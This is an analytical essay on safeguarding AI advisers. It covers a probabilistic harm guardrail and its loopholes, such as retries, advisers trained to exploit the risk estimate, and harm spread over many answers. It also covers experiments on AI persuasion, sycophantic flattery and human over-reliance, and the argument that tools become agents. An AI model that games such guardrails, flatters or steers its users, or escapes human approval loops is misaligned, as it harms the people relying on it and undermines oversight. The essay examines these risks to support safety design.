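The Scientist AI's guardrail, which Bengio and colleagues described in 2026, compares the probability of harm if the system answers with the probability if it abstains. It withholds the answer if answering would raise the log-odds of the harm by at least a trigger value, α. This α is unrelated to the α used to decide which theories to keep. The trigger applies to a single answer, while A_safe limits the increase from the whole deployment.

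The table uses a trigger of 0.1, which allows one answer to raise the odds of harm by about 10%. The fixed limit applies only to the probability of harm after an answer.

| Harm if the adviser is silent | Harm if it answers | Rise in log-odds | Fixed limit of 1% | Trigger of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 20% | None | Withhold | Release |
| 30% | 32% | 0.09 | Withhold | Release |
| 1 in a million | 10 in a million | 2.3 | Release | Withhold |

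The first row shows why the baseline matters. If the shortage will probably kill patients anyway, a fixed limit blocks even advice that would save some of them. But the log-odds trigger has a drawback too, because it releases an answer that adds two percentage points to the risk and withholds one that adds nine in a million. Weighing benefit against loss depends on the added probability, so a designer who uses that method should compare τ with the difference between the first two columns. With a τ of 1%, the guardrail would then release the first and third answers and withhold the second. The log-odds trigger is still useful as a second check, because a tenfold rise in a tiny risk may mean something is wrong.

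Log-odds are infinite at probabilities of 0 and 1, so the calculation replaces any probability below a small number ε with ε. If ε were one in 10,000, both probabilities in the third row would become one in 10,000 and the rise would disappear. A designer worried about one-in-a-million harms needs a much smaller ε.

Bengio and colleagues assume that withholding an answer is the cautious option, and say that the threshold needs separate analysis when it isn't. Suppose a hospital relies on the adviser for dosing schedules. A patient has a 5% chance of serious harm with no schedule, 4% with a careless one and 1% with the standard one. The careless schedule is safer than no schedule, but it raises the log-odds of harm by 1.4 compared with the standard one, so a guardrail using the standard schedule as its baseline withholds it. The hospital should therefore use the standard schedule as the baseline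 and provide it to staff whenever the guardrail withholds an answer.

The guardrail's estimates can also help the code around the Predictor choose between forecasts when publishing any one of them would make it accurate. For example, hospitals might react to a published forecast of a shortage in a way that would make either a 20% or an 80% forecast accurate. The code may then publish 20% because the estimated harm is lower.

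### How well language models judge probabilities

Nobody has built the full Scientist AI, so a ministry that wanted a guardrail today would probably use a language model. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* suggests this as a short-term measure but acknowledges that such models aren't perfectly reliable. The guardrail's estimates need to be calibrated, so that events it rates as 10% likely happen about 10% of the time.

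Models from late 2025 were often poorly calibrated. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) tested several on 300 questions from a prediction market, where people bet on future events. All were overconfident. Claude Opus 4.5 was the best calibrated, with an average gap of 12 percentage points between its confidence and its accuracy. GPT-5.2-XHigh had a gap of nearly 40 points, although it was about as accurate as Opus and wrote 26 times as much output. Every model except Opus had a higher squared error than uninformed guessing.

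*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) asked a model to forecast which open mathematical conjectures it could settle, from a set it had chosen itself. Its forecasts implied that it would solve about 54 of 87, but it solved nine. The forecasts still contained some information, because about 71% of the time a problem it solved had received a higher forecast than a problem it failed.

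A guardrail that ranks answers well can therefore be useful even if its probabilities are wrong. A pharmacist could review the 1% of the ministry's answers that the guardrail ranks riskiest, which is only two a day. But if its ranking were no better than this model's, many dangerous answers would fall outside that 1%.

Results on general forecasting are better, though people disagree about how much better. The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* found that the best language models trailed superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, by 0.017 points of squared error. The institute's 2026 update, *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, reports that several AI systems have probably caught up on the institute's test. Good Judgment objects in *Not So Fast* that the human scores come from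 a single round in 2024. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites another leaderboard where professional forecasters are still ahead of individual bots.

Some ForecastBench questions come with a market price, which a forecaster could copy. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) calculated that 442 of the 527 forecasters on the benchmark had scored worse than the price they were given. None had clearly beaten it once he adjusted for the number of forecasters tested. In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, Guo (2026) tested four leading models on 104 football matches, and none had a lower squared error than the betting market.

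Statistical correction seems to improve language models' forecasts. The system in *AIA Forecaster* (2025) adjusts its forecasts for the models' known biases, and it matched superforecasters on ForecastBench. On a harder set of questions, it did worse than the market consensus, but a combination of the two did better than the consensus alone. A ministry could similarly combine its guardrail's estimates with pharmacists' estimates.

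### Probabilities of one in a million

These tests concern events with ordinary probabilities, so a good score is almost no evidence that a model estimates tiny probabilities well. Suppose a harm has a true probability of one in 1,000 and a model puts it at one in a million. The extra squared error is (0.001 − 0.000001)², or about one in a million. The gap described earlier between superforecasters and language models was 17,000 times as large. A model could therefore rank first on a forecasting leaderboard while underestimating every rare harm by a factor of a thousand.

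The ministry can't check such estimates by counting harms either, since confirming a harm rate below one in a million would take 41 years of harmless answers.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) presents a way to estimate how often a model writes something harmful without waiting for it to happen. The method samples answers from a deliberately unsafe version of the model, then corrects for how much likelier each answer is from that version. For example, if the unsafe version writes a harmful answer once in 100 tries, and each such answer is 10,000 times less likely from the original, then the original's rate is 1/100 × 1/10,000, or one in a million. A few thousand samples from the unsafe version are enough to estimate this rate.

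*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) takes another approach, dividing a rare event into stages and multiplying their probabilities. If each of six stages has a one-in-ten chance, the event has a one-in-a-million chance, but each stage is common enough to measure.

Such estimates can still be far off. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) used 100 to 1,000 test questions to forecast the risk from the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 questions in real use. The better of two methods had an average logarithmic error of 1.67, equivalent to being wrong by a factor of at least five.

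More importantly, these methods measure what a model writes. They work for text that people can recognise as harmful, such as instructions for a poison, but they can't estimate the chance that a sensible-looking recipe damages the liver, because that depends on chemistry and patients.

One remedy is to leave a margin for error. If the guardrail may underestimate a risk by a factor of ten, it should withhold any answer whose estimated risk reaches a tenth of the threshold τ. The designer can estimate this factor for common harms by comparing past estimates with what happened, but must largely guess it for one-in-a-million harms.

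### Retrying until an answer passes

Letting an adviser retry after the guardrail rejects its answer makes a harmful release more likely. Suppose 90% of its drafts on a dangerous topic would cause harm, and the guardrail wrongly passes 1% of the harmful drafts and correctly passes 80% of the harmless ones. A single attempt has a 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.9% chance of releasing a harmful answer and a 0.1 × 0.8 = 8% chance of releasing a harmless one. If the adviser retries until a draft passes, the chance that the released answer is harmful rises to 0.9 ÷ 8.9, or about 10%. This is about 11 times the risk of a single attempt, even though the threshold τ is unchanged.

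The designer can limit retries to one or two, after which the system sends the question to a person. People can also retry by rewording a question, so the limit should cover similar questions from the same office.

If developers reward an adviser for answers that pass the guardrail, it may learn what the guardrail misses. Bengio and colleagues list as an open problem how to make sure that the system proposing actions hasn't learned to exploit loopholes in the risk estimate. Developers should therefore never use the guardrail's decisions to train the adviser.

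Questions with almost impossible premises create another loophole, because the data hardly constrain the answers. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* proposes rejecting questions whose premise is too improbable, especially if harm could result. This rule could also block questions from a ministry that wants to prepare for an extremely rare epidemic, and such preparation may be one of the best reasons to consult an adviser.

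### Harm spread over many answers

Many small diversions of solvent may each pass the guardrail and still add up to a shortage. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that limiting the risk from each answer doesn't guarantee a limit on the total risk, and that a real deployment would have to establish how the two are related.

If the increases in log-odds can be added together, the designer can set a total allowance and subtract each answer's increase from it. Dose conversions use almost none of the allowance, while a new recipe might use 0.05. When the allowance runs out, people have to review every answer that carries any risk. This is more practical than dividing the allowance equally. With an A_safe of 0.69 for a year and 73,000 answers, each answer could add only 0.0000095, far less than any guardrail could measure.

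The combined increase isn't always the sum of the separate increases, as with the solvent and temperature that are toxic only in combination. The guardrail therefore needs access to earlier answers when it assesses a new one, and the 2026 design allows this. That access won't help if someone asks about the solvent in one office and the temperature in another, unless the offices share their records.

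### Harms that nobody specified

A guardrail that estimates only deaths from impurities will release the plan for the idle line, because it doesn't count harm from the epilepsy drug shortage. An impact penalty may catch harms that the specification leaves out, but the guardrail still needs a broader definition of harm.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* proposes writing the definition of harm in ordinary language and having the guardrail consider several interpretations. "Harm to patients" might mean harm to patients who take the antibiotic, or to any patient. Suppose the idle line has a one-in-10,000 chance of causing harm under the first reading and a 30% chance under the second. The guardrail withholds a plan if it is too likely to violate any plausible reading, so it judges this plan by the 30% chance.

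The definition should also describe an event that would be unusual without the adviser. In a large country, some patient will almost certainly miss a dose this year whatever the adviser says, so we can't tell from that event what an answer changed. "More than 500 epilepsy patients go without medicine for a week" is a better definition.

Bengio and colleagues say that what counts as harm is a difficult moral question that people should decide. They add that a definition that held up against a system trying to get around it would arguably solve the whole problem of aligning AI with human values. They require less of their own definition because it affects only the guardrail and the safety analysis, and nothing rewards the Predictor for getting around it.

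Even a good definition of harm depends on accurate records. As long as hospitals report every death, the theories "this recipe kills patients" and "this recipe leads to recorded deaths" fit the data equally well. If a manufacturer starts hiding deaths, the data will favour the second theory, and the guardrail may learn to estimate only recorded deaths. Bengio and colleagues show that with a small enough α, the guardrail probably keeps both theories until the first failure. If the definition of harm includes tampering with records, the guardrail could then block an answer that would lead to the first tampering. It offers less protection against tampering that began before anyone collected the data.

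### The cost of refusing

Suppose one in 100,000 of the ministry's answers is dangerous, and the guardrail withholds 99% of the dangerous answers and 1% of the harmless ones. It would withhold an average of 0.72 dangerous answers and 730 harmless ones a year, or about 1,000 harmless answers for every dangerous one.

If one harmful answer does as much damage as losing a million useful ones, the guardrail is well worth using, since the ministry loses 730 useful answers to prevent damage equal to losing about 720,000. If a harmful answer is only as bad as losing 1,000 useful ones, the guardrail does slightly more harm than good. A guardrail that makes this many mistakes should therefore screen only for harms worse than losing about 1,000 useful answers, and minor faults should be left to ordinary review.

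The cautious rules can block far more useful answers than this. A theory may fit every observation so far and still predict that the next recipe will be the first to kill someone. Bengio and colleagues don't yet have a limit on how much useful behaviour such theories can block. They suggest that a mentor could demonstrate harmless behaviour, which would give the system evidence against these theories. In the meantime, if a ministry's adviser refuses 40 harmless questions a day, officials may switch to one with no guardrail.

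A refusal also gives something away. If the guardrail withholds one recipe out of ten, a malicious reader knows which one to investigate.

Sending withheld answers to a human reviewer recovers many of the useful ones, and 730 a year is manageable. This is reasonable when the danger is a toxic impurity, because reading the recipe doesn't hurt the reviewer. But if the danger is a persuasive message, reading the answer would expose the reviewer to it, so the reviewer should see only the question and the guardrail's estimate.

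## Putting an adviser into use

A guardrail checks an answer before anyone reads it. After that, any harm the answer does depends on the person who acts on it, and recent experiments show in some detail how people respond to AI advice.

### How well AI systems persuade

In 2012, the main evidence that an oracle could persuade people was a handful of games in which Yudkowsky played a confined AI. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants. In the first three, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a person, and rated it again. A control group discussed a non-political topic with an AI.

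| Human persuaders | Shift in ratings, in points | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues themselves and spent about eight paid hours preparing. When 43 of the debaters returned after practising against the AI that had beaten them, the AI still led by 4.1 points.

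The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can say. Its replies averaged 294 words and took less than a second, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and the number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Conversations with more claims persuaded people more. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and participants could hardly tell when a persuader was making things up.

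In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking with the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence compared with the control group, and talking with a professional canvasser raised it by 7 pence. Five to ten months later, the AI's average effect on political attitudes had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the researchers could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect.

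The researchers instructed the AI to persuade, so these results show what it can do when asked. An adviser will do the same unasked only if its training rewards it. But a designer can no longer assume that today's systems are too weak to find an answer that steers the user. Limiting replies to about 50 words would remove the AI's lead over expert humans in persuasion, but would also leave less room to mention the solvent. Hiding users' personal details from the adviser may help less. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) cites one study in which messages tailored to readers' psychological profiles were more persuasive, and another in which tailoring had only small effects.

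### Flattery

An adviser can also please its readers by agreeing with them. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 language models and found that they endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. When members of an online forum had judged the writer of a post to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time.

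The researchers then had 800 people discuss a quarrel from their own lives with one of two chatbots, one flattering and one disapproving. People who talked to the flattering chatbot rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale than the others did, and they were about 10% less willing to make amends. They also rated its replies more highly and were more inclined to use it again. In a separate experiment, participants trusted a reply less when they believed an AI had written it, but it influenced them just as much.

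The experiments had no neutral chatbot, because participants tended to read neutral replies as agreement. They therefore can't separate the effects of flattery and criticism. They do show why grading advice by readers' ratings is dangerous, since people gave higher ratings to the replies that made them surer of themselves.

Staying close to human advice offers little protection here, as with other common human mistakes. In answers to everyday questions, people endorsed the asker's actions 39% of the time. If reviewers give endorsements the highest scores, a quantilizer drawing on such answers with a *q* of 0.39 or less will endorse every plan an official brings.

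### Following wrong advice

In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked 3,132 people about obscure visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. They chose questions that their AI system almost always got wrong. Participants could always decline to answer.

In one experiment, people without AI declined to answer 44% of the questions, while people who could consult it declined 3%. In another, access to the AI raised average confidence from 30 to 76 out of 100, while the rate of correct answers fell from 28% to 10%. Paying people 10 cents for a right answer and charging them 10 cents for a wrong one made them consult the AI less and answer more accurately. But even when the experimenters reminded people of these stakes before every question, those with access to the AI declined only 8% of the questions,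 compared with 41% for those without it. The effect was about as large when the advice appeared automatically.

The experimenters picked questions the AI would fail, so the loss of accuracy is weak evidence about ordinary use. The loss of "I don't know" answers matters more for the ministry, because an official who doesn't know enough to judge a plan should say so.

Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave found similar results in a study where the advice was sometimes right. People solved reasoning puzzles alone or with a chatbot that gave either the correct answer or a confident wrong one (Wharton Executive Education, 2026). Participants accepted the wrong answers 80% of the time, according to The Next Web's *Wharton researchers coined ‘cognitive surrender’*.

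Expertise helps, but not enough. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Training people to use AI doesn't solve the problem either. NEJM Clinician summarises a trial in which 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour AI course could consult ChatGPT about six fictitious patients. Those who received deliberately flawed suggestions did significantly worse than those who received error-free ones.

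Yudkowsky admitted in 2012 that he had made little progress in stating what people gain when a human approves a machine's suggestion. These experiments offer a rough way to measure part of that gain. If reviewers accept 80% of wrong answers, a ministry whose guardrail lets through ten harmful answers a year would still act on eight of them.

### When everyone has the same adviser

Shared advice can also make people's decisions more alike, including their mistakes. When the suggestion shown to the radiologists was wrong, an inexperienced reader was wrong about 80% of the time. If two such readers see the same wrong suggestion and otherwise judge independently, both will be wrong about 64% of the time. A second opinion is therefore much less useful when it comes from someone who has consulted the same adviser.

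The average error rate can hide the risk of many users making the same mistake at once. Suppose ten hospitals each choose the wrong substitute for an antibiotic 5% of the time. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten are wrong at once is about one in ten trillion. If they all follow one adviser that is wrong 5% of the time, the chance is 5%. The expected number of hospitals making the mistake is 0.5 in both cases, but when the shared adviser is wrong, patients can't get the right substitute at any of the ten.

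Good advice can fail when everyone follows it. If the adviser correctly tells each hospital which supplier is cheapest, the hospitals may all order from that supplier and exhaust its stock. Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* notes that people regularly accuse navigation apps of making traffic worse by sending many drivers along routes that would be fastest for any one of them.

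### Which of these effects an objective would count

| Effect | Encouraged by | What could count it as a cost |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Scoring by results, such as vials delivered | An impact penalty that includes readers' beliefs |
| Flattery | Scoring by the reader's approval | Marks from reviewers with no stake in the plan |
| Over-reliance | Scoring by how often people follow the advice or return | A test of whether readers catch planted errors |
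| Uniformity | Any score that treats each reader separately | A penalty calculated across all readers together |

A counterfactual oracle's score comes only from answers that nobody reads, so it neither rewards nor discourages these effects. The Scientist AI's training also removes the reward for influencing readers, but it doesn't measure how much they come to depend on the AI. People can rely too much on an adviser even when it isn't manipulative. The film questions caused a system to give wrong answers, and people followed them anyway.

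An impact penalty could in principle include these effects, but the version that excludes the message from R would leave out all four. A guardrail could also miss them, because one flattering reply adds almost nothing to the probability of a specified harm, even if a thousand such replies leave officials unable to recognise a bad plan. The ministry therefore has to measure these effects in people.

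### A trial with three groups

Existing experiments leave out comparisons that the ministry needs. The physicians' trial compared wrong advice with right advice, so it can't show whether either group did better than physicians working alone. Marcoccia and colleagues compared AI advice with no advice, so their results can't show whether a confident colleague would have misled people just as badly. A better trial would work like this:

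1. The ministry randomly assigns pharmacists and officials to an AI adviser, an experienced human adviser or no adviser.
2. Everyone decides what to do about the same ten past shortages, whose outcomes are known to the organisers. "I don't know" is always a permitted answer.
3. In two of the ten cases, the AI and the human adviser recommend the same bad plan, such as one that uses up the solvent.
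4. The organisers record whether each decision was right, how confident the person was, which side effects they noticed, and how often two people in the same group chose the same plan.
5. Some months later, everyone handles new cases without an adviser, which shows whether they have lost any skill.

Participants should be able to question a live adviser or ignore it. Shaw told PsyPost, in *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender*, that showing people a ready-made AI answer differs from letting them decide whether and how to consult an assistant. A fourth group could use an AI limited to replies of human length and speed, to measure how much of any difference comes from the volume of text.

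The ministry needs about 290 decisions per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in correct decisions from 80% to 70%. It should recruit about 160 people for each group, because the most important comparison uses only the two planted errors and one person's decisions tend to resemble each other.

The results would also show how accurate the adviser has to be. Suppose people are right 70% of the time on their own, 90% with good advice and 20% with bad advice. If the adviser is wrong in a fraction *e* of cases, people's accuracy with it is 0.9 − 0.7*e*, which is above 70% as long as *e* is below about 29%. Most competent advisers would be wrong less often than that. But the calculation counts all mistakes equally, and the trial may find that the mistakes people make with an adviser are rarer but worse.

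### Why systems that act may win

All this assumes that the adviser remains an adviser. Gwern argues that it probably won't, for two separate reasons.

The economic argument for agents has four premises. The first is that people want results more than advice. A driver wants to arrive, and a ministry wants vials in hospitals. The second is that human approval becomes the slowest step. Suppose the adviser drafts a purchase order in one minute and an official takes nine minutes to check it. Making the adviser ten times faster cuts the total from 10 minutes to 9.1, while removing the official cuts it to one. The third is that human checks lose their value as the machine improves. In "advanced chess", where people play with computer help, the human players at first chose most of the moves. By around 2007, Gwern writes, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking on the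 wrong square. The fourth is that somebody will choose to use agents, and in a competitive market or a war the others will have to follow.

The second argument is that agents will also be better at answering questions. A system that chooses its own data can learn much faster than one that learns from whatever it is given. Suppose the ministry's chemists need to know which of 1,024 temperature settings is the first to spoil a drug. A system that chooses each test can halve the remaining range every time and find the answer in ten tests. A system given randomly chosen settings would typically need hundreds. AlphaGo first learned to predict human moves, but became superhuman only by playing against itself.

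Gwern adds a short proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, since an agent can always restrict itself to giving answers. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn in which cases acting doesn't help, and enough time to benefit from its exploration.

The economic argument is the stronger of the two. Many of the actions in the argument about intelligence have no effect outside the computer, such as deciding which part of an input to study, how long to calculate, or how large to make each training step. An adviser can do all of these and still leave every decision about the world to people. The proof shows only that the best agent is no worse than an adviser as a source of answers. It doesn't show how large any advantage is, and it doesn't account for the damage an agent might do while exploring.

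### Services and predictions

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, reached a different economic conclusion in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). Gwern summarises it as the claim that narrow tools will prevail despite the benefits of agency. Drexler pictured advanced AI as a large collection of services, each performing a limited task. One might forecast demand for antibiotics, another might design a production schedule, and others would help build new services. Together they could automate most work without any one system pursuing a goal across the whole economy.

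The weak point is the connection between the services. The ministry has a set of tools when an official reads the forecast, requests a schedule and decides whether to order the raw material. But if software passes each result to the next service and then places the order, the combined services act as an agent, even though each one is narrow.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* replies to the argument about learning by arguing that scientific discovery doesn't need agents trained by reinforcement, because predictions can be used to choose experiments. Suppose a predictor gives a new solvent-free process a 50% chance of working. It gives a small trial batch a 0.9 probability of succeeding if the process works and 0.1 if it doesn't. For a favourable opinion from a panel of chemists, the probabilities are 0.6 if the process works and 0.4 if it doesn't. By the standard measure of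 information, the trial batch would provide 0.53 bits on average and the panel 0.03. A short program can rank the two, and the chemists decide whether to run the batch.

This recovers much of the advantage of choosing one's data, although each experiment still has to wait for human approval. The delay probably matters little for a year-long drug trial, but a great deal for a search that needs a million quick tests.

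The proposal also uses predictors to oversee agents, by estimating the harm from each action before the agent takes it. Such a predictor remains an adviser only if a person reads the estimate. If the estimate automatically blocks or permits an action, the predictor is part of the agent. That may be a good use for it, but the safety case then has to cover the whole system. A trusted guardrail could make companies more willing to deploy agents.

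### From planner to agent in a few lines

Karnofsky's tool and agent differ only in their last step, so a user can convert one into the other with a short loop:

1. Ask the adviser for the best next step towards the goal.
2. Carry out that step through a payment system, an email account or a factory's controls.
3. Add the result to the data and go back to the first step.

A user can turn an adviser into an agent by having software carry out its answers automatically, which requires no access to the adviser's code or training. The adviser's incentives may stay the same, but some of the protections around it disappear. Nobody reads an answer before it takes effect, so nobody can object to it. Limiting answers to five bits makes persuasion almost impossible, but five bits are enough to choose among 32 commands. Since each step depends on the last, a quantilizer's increases in risk can multiply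 across steps.

The second route changes the objective but leaves the output the same. YouTube's recommender once predicted which video a user would watch next. According to Gwern, YouTube then trained it with reinforcement learning to account for the later effects of its recommendations. The system still only suggested videos, but the lead researcher called this the largest improvement from a single launch in two years and explained, "We can really lead the users toward a different state".

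Even Google Maps, Karnofsky's example of a tool, may have moved in this direction. Gwern argues that Google wants traffic and advertising revenue, tests variations of the app on its users and learns from what drivers do next. If Google keeps the version people use most, it is selecting advice by its consequences, even if no engineer intends this.

People can also turn a tool into an agent if they stop checking it. Gwern cites signs that operational pressure was turning American drone crews into rubber stamps. If the ministry's officials approve every order within five seconds, the approval button only adds a delay. Planting an occasional bad order would show whether the officials still read what they approve. If they catch fewer than an agreed share of the planted orders, say half, the ministry should assess its adviser as an agent.

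### The evidence by 2026

Demand for agents has grown roughly as Gwern expected. In 2025, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* described the leading AI companies as increasingly focused on systems that plan and act across almost any task. In 2026, researchers were testing agents that browse the web, merge code and manage security settings. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that political campaigns and covert influence operations use AI to hold text conversations with voters without a human canvasser.

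Hundreds of millions of people still use advisers every week, however, in the form of general-purpose chatbots. Their popularity is limited evidence for Drexler, because each chatbot is a single system that answers questions on almost everything, rather than a collection of narrow services. It also doesn't settle whether acting makes a system more intelligent, since developers often sell the same model as both a chatbot and an agent.

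*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* calls on policymakers to apply the precautionary principle, which means avoiding potentially catastrophic experiments while the likelihood of disaster is unknown. It also asks policymakers, researchers and developers to favour non-agentic AI. If companies build agents anyway, it suggests limiting the agents' knowledge, permitted actions and planning horizons, and using a trustworthy predictor as a guardrail. Cheng and colleagues propose that regulators require models to be tested for flattery before release.

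A law that favours tools has to define them, and the loop shows that a definition based on the model alone won't work. A more practical rule would cover what the surrounding software may do. An auditor can check whether a program is able to spend money, send messages or change a machine's settings without a person's approval. This check would still miss the recommender that changed only its objective, so the auditor should also ask which records the developer uses to train the system and to choose between versions.

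Such rules slow down the buyers who follow them. If the ministry must approve every order and a private hospital chain doesn't have to, the chain will buy the scarce antibiotic first. A rule that covers all buyers removes this disadvantage within one country, though foreign buyers could still act faster.

### Honest answers for people who mean harm

Suppose someone asks which impurities the antibiotic's batch tests would fail to detect. An inspector needs the answer to improve the tests, and a poisoner could use it to evade them. A proper scoring rule, an erasure event and consequence-invariant training are all meant to make the answer accurate, and accuracy makes it more useful to both the inspector and the poisoner.

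The quantilizer comes closest to being an exception. With a *q* of 0.01, it helps a suspicious stranger at most 100 times as often as the pharmacist it draws on would. This protection comes from the pharmacist's judgement, and a malicious operator could replace her with a less scrupulous source.

Preventing misuse therefore falls to the guardrail, which has to take account of who is asking when it estimates risk. Suppose a poisoner who gets the answer has a 5% chance of causing the harm. If one in 10,000 people using the inspectors' accounts is a poisoner, the risk from answering is 5 in a million. If the question comes from the public and one asker in 100 is a poisoner, the risk is 5 in 10,000. With a τ of one in 10,000, the guardrail allows an answer to the inspector but not to the public. The ministry then needs a reliable way to identify inspectors, because a poisoner with a stolen password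 could get the answer. It also has to watch for poisoners who split the question into several that each look harmless.

The operator may intend harm. In a passage of *Superintelligence* that Gwern quotes, Bostrom warned that an oracle could give its operators decisive power, which they might not use for the common good. He thought the choice of questions, their order, and who receives the answers could matter a great deal. A minister could ask for the most persuasive way to defend an unfair rationing plan, or for a political opponent's weaknesses. A guardrail that checks only for deaths would allow both requests.

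Somebody has to decide which questions the adviser answers, and each candidate has a drawback. The developer knows the system best, but Hackenburg and colleagues point out that suppliers could gain influence by deciding which positions their models will argue for, even if everyone has equal access. The ministry knows its needs, but it shouldn't be the only judge of its own requests. A legislature has the authority to set limits for everyone, but it can't rule on 200 questions a day.

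Several bodies could share the decision. Legislators would define which harms justify a refusal and which groups, such as inspectors, may ask about dangerous subjects. The developer would enforce those limits, and the ministry could add stricter ones for its own staff. An independent body would hear complaints about refusals and inspect a record of the questions, including the minister's. That record would be sensitive because it would show which weaknesses worried the inspectors.
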